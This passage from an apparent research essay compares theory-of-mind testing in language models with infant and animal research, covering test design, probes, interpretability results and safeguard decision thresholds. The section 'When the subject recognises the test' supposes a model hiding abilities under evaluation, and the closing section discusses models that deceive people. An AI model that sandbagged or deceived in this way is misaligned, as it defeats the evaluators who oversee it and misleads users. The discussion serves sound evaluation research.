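Proponents and sceptics would first have to agree on the stories. If proponents wrote them all, they might overlook the cases that expose a shortcut, as Kosinski did in his first version. Sceptics might choose stories because models fail them. A public competition attached to Humanity's First Exam, which runs until 15 December 2026, deliberately selects for such failures. Rojas reports that it offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that models still get wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to measure how common they are. In a joint project, each side could write half the templates and reject any of the other side's stories whose answers it thought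 debatable.

The two sides would also have to agree in advance on the wording and the scoring rule, because otherwise they could honestly report very different figures for the same model. A proponent could report that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averages 64% across the four scores in the table above. A sceptic could require it to be right with both "thinks" and "looks", in which case it could score at most 19% on true beliefs.

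The two sides would need a similar agreement about prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts whose scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best-scoring prompt will look almost 6 points better than it is. Proponents can fairly argue that a model should be tested with a good prompt. Letting them choose one on practice stories and then scoring the model on new stories would satisfy both sides.

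Predictions are useful only if the two sides expect different results. The glass-container stories, together with the control question about what a photograph of the room would show, could provide such a test. Proponents could predict that a model that answers the photograph question correctly will also say correctly where John will look, about as often as people do. Sceptics could predict that it will still name the first location. The two sides could also agree beforehand on how large a difference from people would count.

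Registering these predictions in advance would prove less than it does for infants. Anyone with access to a model can run a thousand stories in an afternoon before registering a prediction, while nobody could secretly test 800 toddlers first. A joint project could address this by registering its predictions before a developer releases a model and having a third party keep the stories secret until then. The network of government AI institutes behind the NAAIMES guidance would be a sensible candidate. The project should also include some downloadable models, so that other researchers can repeat at least part of it after the commercial ones are withdrawn.

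Finally, the researchers would have to publish whatever they found. Trott and colleagues reported results for all 41 models they tested, including the 27 with no reliable sensitivity to what the character knew. If 41 separate teams had each tested one model, and only the successful teams had published, readers would have seen only the 14 successes. A journal could prevent this by accepting the study before the results are known, as one did for the two-laboratory repeat of Southgate and colleagues' experiment.

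## Where does the comparison between children and AI models break down?

A joint test of language models would take most of its rules from research on children. The psychologist Michael Frank argued in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) that methods from developmental psychology can help researchers work out what abstractions lie behind a model's behaviour.

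*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) draws on animal research to ask evaluators to avoid crediting a system with too little as well as too much. Early studies concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. In these studies, an experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. But the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

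Language models have failed at arithmetic because of how numbers are split into tokens, which would not affect a child. A common number such as 100 is a single token, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 reaches the model in awkward chunks. Models do much better when researchers reduce the problems this splitting causes.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes the most detailed requests, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which summarises a lecture she gave in 2025. She has six principles:

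1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in the subject.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other ways of producing the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items.
4. Find out how the subject produces its answers.
5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Analyse the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell illustrates the second principle with a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up, and a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, as if they preferred a helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill only after getting help. When it bounced in both scenes, infants chose the two shapes equally often. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes might have made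 the circle's goal unclear. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. She thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth.

These recommendations don't require a model to resemble a child. But a method that works with children may depend on something true of children but not of models.

### A test that works for people may not work for machines

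Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, also wants AI researchers to learn from psychology, but warns against giving psychological tests directly to machines. One of his examples is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person completes a three-by-three grid of symbols. People who do well on it tend to reason well about unfamiliar problems. Computer programs have outscored most people since the 1990s, but their designers helped a lot by translating the puzzles into a convenient form. Like the robot that touches its forehead in the mirror test, such a program can pass without the ability the test measures in people.

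Some tests rely on the subject's natural behavior. Newborn chicks follow an object they have imprinted on, and researchers used this tendency to show that chicks remember hidden objects. The experiment would be useless with an AI system that doesn't imprint. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind says more generally that psychological tests rely on many assumptions that may not hold for language models.

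Mitchell's group found a case where the same score meant different things. They gave people and AI models puzzles about coloured grids and asked for both the answer and the rule. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, a Gemini model used a rule about the numbers that encoded the colours.

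Convergent validity is harder to establish in models than in children. Psychologists trust explicit false-belief tests partly because children who pass one tend to pass others. Models might show the same correlations only because larger models do better at nearly everything. If two tests each correlate at 0.8 with model size, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other (0.8 × 0.8) even if they have nothing else in common. Age can also produce such correlations in children, but psychologists can control for this by testing hundreds of unrelated children of the same age. Evaluators have only a few families of models, and Burden doubts that these form a single population.

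Evaluators therefore have to establish which abilities go together in models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) offers initial, suggestive evidence that language models' theory of mind is functionally connected to their ability to work out what speakers mean.

Some tests for models haven't been properly checked on people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, two of them about theory of mind. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time, so a model that scored 100% on these benchmarks would not be answering as people do. Many questions were about matters of judgement, such as irony or morality, so this figure doesn't apply to the Sally-Anne story.

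### Models have no known adult form

Nearly all infants grow into adults who understand that people can be wrong. When a toddler fails a false-belief test, psychologists know that this understanding will probably develop within a few years, so they can reasonably ask whether the toddler already has an early form of it.

The fact that children later pass false-belief tests is only a weak reason to interpret their early failures charitably. Most toddlers will also learn long division, but that doesn't show they can already do it. Perner and Wellman know that three-year-olds will come to understand belief, but still think they lack the concept at that age.

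Adult performance, the end point of children's development, is more useful for checking a test. The adults in ManyBabies 2 looked where the researchers had predicted, so the films can detect an understanding of what the bear knows, at least in adults. If the adults had failed too, the researchers would have concluded that the films were flawed.

Evaluators have no group of models that everyone agrees can understand belief. They can give the same stories to people, but this only shows whether the stories are clear. A model that understands belief might still fail for reasons that don't affect people, such as the way it splits text into tokens. A password-locked model is a partial substitute because evaluators know that it has a hidden ability. The finished version of a model can serve the same purpose when evaluators test its earlier versions. Because Hu and Frank knew the model would have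 an ability by the end of training, they could say that their easier tests detected it earlier in training.

Next year's model is a different system from this year's, not a grown-up version of it, and may pass by a different method. An evaluator who thinks a failed test was unfair therefore needs evidence about the test, such as answers in the wrong format, and not just the expectation that models will improve.

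### Models have read about the tests

Unlike infants, language models have probably been trained on many accounts of the Sally and Anne story, along with explanations of what the right answer is supposed to show. The problem goes beyond contamination with particular test items, because almost any fiction can teach a model about mistaken beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of Little Red Riding Hood, who doesn't know that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place.

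Children learn from stories and conversation too, and their mastery of language is closely linked to their theory of mind, so learning about beliefs from text is not a reason to dismiss what a model has learned. But children also learn from pretend play and from sharing attention with other people. Models learn almost entirely from text, and they need several orders of magnitude more language than a child before they start to pass false-belief tests.

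Success in an unfamiliar situation is strong evidence that a child isn't following a simple rule, so it would be informative if a toddler expected Sally to act on a lie about her marble. The same success is weaker evidence for a model, which has read about countless people who acted on lies and could have learned a separate rule for that. Because a model's education is very different from a child's, comparisons with children's ages are also misleading. A model that scores as well as a six-year-old may do much worse than a six-year-old at something the stories don't cover.

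### More trials, exact copies and training records

In other ways, evaluators are much better off than infant researchers. An infant may provide only one useful look before getting bored, while a model can answer thousands of questions. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this helps. If one trial has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar trials has a reliability of:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

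If one trial has a reliability of 0.2, 100 trials together have a reliability of 0.96. In the earlier example, relying on a single look made a true correlation of 0.5 appear as 0.2. With 100 trials, it would appear as 0.44. Researchers can reasonably blame unreliable measurement when two tests of infants disagree, but evaluators have much less reason to do so when two tests of AI models disagree, provided that they use many different stories and enough different models.

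Evaluators can also start every trial with an identical copy of the model. Each infant in Onishi and Baillargeon's study saw only one ending, because seeing one would have affected how the infant responded to another. Four-year-olds did better on the true-belief control if it came before the false-belief story. Evaluators can give a model both versions in separate trials without one affecting its answer to the other. This requires a fixed version of the model. Frank (2023) complained in an online thread that chat models were not reproducible because users could not specify a version or control the randomness in the answers.

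For some models, researchers also have a record of training. *Mechanist* (2026), which reports experiments by an AI research system, follows Pythia-1B from step 2,000 of its training to step 143,000. The experiments identified "belief heads", components that the model relies on when somebody's stated belief conflicts with a fact, and measured how much damage switching them off did at each stage. The damage and the model's ability changed together during training, which suggests that the ability came from these heads. A developmental psychologist can test a child again at four, but can't go back and give the same child a newly invented test at two.

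### Finding a belief inside a model

The greatest advantage AI evaluators have over researchers who study infants is access to a model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes evidence about what a model does, what information it contains, and whether it uses that information. Researchers who study infants mostly have the first kind of evidence, about what infants do.

Early work used probes to look for the information. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that probes generally detected the true state of the story more easily than a character's belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used much the same method to find beliefs in models that process video.

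A probe can show that a model's activity contains information about what Sally saw, but not that the model uses it to answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Zhu and co-workers did this by pushing the model's activity in the directions their probes had found, and its performance on theory-of-mind questions changed.

A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form the researchers did not expect. Researchers trained a small model on moves in the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in its activity. Simple probes found it only when the researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

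Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and worked out how Llama-3-70B arrives at an answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model says coffee. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is tea. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the end of the second question into the same point in the first. The result depended on which of the model's layers, or successive stages of processing, they copied:

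| Where the copied state came from | Model's answer to the first story |
|---|---|
| Nothing copied | Coffee |
| Middle layers (34 to 52) | Beer |
| Late layers (after 56) | Tea |

The late layers contained the answer itself. "Beer" is more surprising because it is wrong in both stories. The middle layers apparently contained something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model uses another lookback when a story says whether one character can see what another is doing.

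This is strong evidence that the model didn't simply recall a familiar ending. But the researchers studied 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they learned how it succeeds but not how often. The result also doesn't settle the dispute between rich and lean interpretations, because a record of who put what in which container is close to registration, which Apperly and Butterfill think infants use instead of a concept of belief.

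### From a stored belief to an action

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives an example of information that a probe can read but that doesn't do what a researcher might assume. The models in the study read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At each colour word, a probe on one model could tell perfectly whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality. Yet this was not where the model kept the two apart. When the researchers changed the component that stored the colour, they could change answers about reality almost as easily as answers about Anna's belief.

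The choice between belief and reality happened later, at the end of the question. The researchers took a small part of the model's activity from a sentence about what somebody believed about a different object, and inserted it there. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour of the other object. When they removed the corresponding part from OLMo 2's normal processing, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

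The components that control a model's answers about beliefs may not be specific to beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that a component that controls answers about one kind of unreal situation, such as a hypothetical, also largely controls answers about beliefs, paintings and the past. People can reason correctly about pictures but not about beliefs. Older autistic children, for example, pass the false-photograph task but fail the false-belief test. Evaluators can't assume that the same contrast exists in models. The experiments used small models and stated the colours directly, so they didn't test whether models work out what a person saw in the same way that they work out what a photograph shows.

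The second study also included a task that didn't involve beliefs, in which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Changing one component of a small Qwen model always changed the colour the model reported, but never who got the object. Changing another always changed who got the object, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in a second model, Falcon3.

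If beliefs work similarly, a researcher could find the part of a model that controls its answers about what Mary knows about the mouldy chips without finding the part that controls its prediction that she will pay. The obvious next experiment is to change a stored belief while a model plays a cooperative game, which requires it to use its partner's belief without being asked about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports no known study that has done this.

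### When the subject recognises the test

Infants can't guess that an experiment is about false beliefs, but older children try to guess what the experimenter wants. Four-year-olds may fail the true-belief control because they suspect a trick.

A child gets the idea that they are being tested from the adult's odd behaviour, but a model can get it from the story alone, since two containers and a character who leaves the room are a strong clue. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues on whether models can distinguish a test from real use, but describes the evidence on self-knowledge in AI agents as sparse.

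A model that recognises a test may do better or worse on it than it would in ordinary use. It might reason carefully about people's beliefs only because a question looks like a theory-of-mind problem, and overlook them when helping a customer. Or it might have learned to hide certain abilities when it seems to be under evaluation. Infant researchers don't have to worry about this second possibility, because a bored infant may not show what it understands but isn't hiding it. Even after careful elicitation, a model's failure is therefore slightly weaker evidence of inability than it looks.

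Researchers gave the question they asked four-year-olds a clearer purpose by adding a cow who was mistaken. Evaluators can similarly put a false-belief problem inside an ordinary task, such as answering a customer's email. Because the email is also longer and messier than the story, evaluators need to include a comparison question that doesn't involve beliefs. If moving from the story to the email lowers a model's score by 30 points on the belief question but only 5 points on a question about the delivery date, the extra length probably doesn't explain the other 25 points. The model may have identified the original story as a test, or it may have failed to identify the customer's belief as relevant.

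### What each error costs

Burden describes Morgan's canon, a tradition in animal research of not crediting an animal with a sophisticated ability until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations. This is a sensible default for a scientist because a false claim can mislead a whole field for years, while a later study can still find an ability that an earlier one missed. The primatologist Frans de Waal has warned about the opposite error, dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human, which he calls anthropodenial.

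An evaluator often has to make a decision before the science is settled. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model can work out what people wrongly believe and use this to manipulate them. Adding a safeguard is worthwhile if:

*p* > cost of an unneeded safeguard / (cost of an unneeded safeguard + cost of a missing one)

If leaving out a needed safeguard would be ten times as bad as adding an unneeded one, the evaluator should add the safeguard whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose another evaluator must decide whether to certify the model as reliable enough to advise people in a dispute. If wrongly certifying it would be ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the evaluator should certify it only if the probability that the model has the necessary ability is above 10/11, or about 91%.

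The table applies both standards to some of the earlier examples, assuming that the chance was 50% before the test. For simplicity, it treats the two evaluators as interested in the same ability:

| Test result | Chance that the model has the ability | Leave out the safeguard? | Certify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with a bad prompt | 38% | No | No |
| Fails after careful elicitation | 5% | Yes | No |
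| Passes one story, if the alternative is guessing | 64% | No | No |
| Passes five stories, if the alternative is guessing | 95% | No | Yes |
| Passes five stories, if the alternative is always naming the first location | 37% | No | No |

In three of the five rows, the evaluators should treat the model as both possibly dangerous and not reliable enough. These judgments are compatible because the evaluators are guarding against different errors. The last row shows why the second evaluator must require true-belief controls.

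The two evaluators also need to know different things. Burden criticises safety evaluations for asking whether a model can *ever* do something dangerous, because the answer is weak evidence of how it will usually behave. But that may be the right question for manipulation. If a model deceives people in only 5% of attempts, someone who uses it on 50 people has a 92% chance of deceiving at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. By the same arithmetic, an adviser that is right 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting 50 cases right in a row.

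Acting on weak evidence can also cause harm. Burden points out that AI systems can harm people by doing too little, such as a medical system that fails some of its patients, and an unneeded safeguard could cause the same kind of harm. The tenfold ratios here are only illustrations. Evaluators should set real ones before they see a model's scores. Otherwise, they can choose whichever ratio supports the decision they already prefer.
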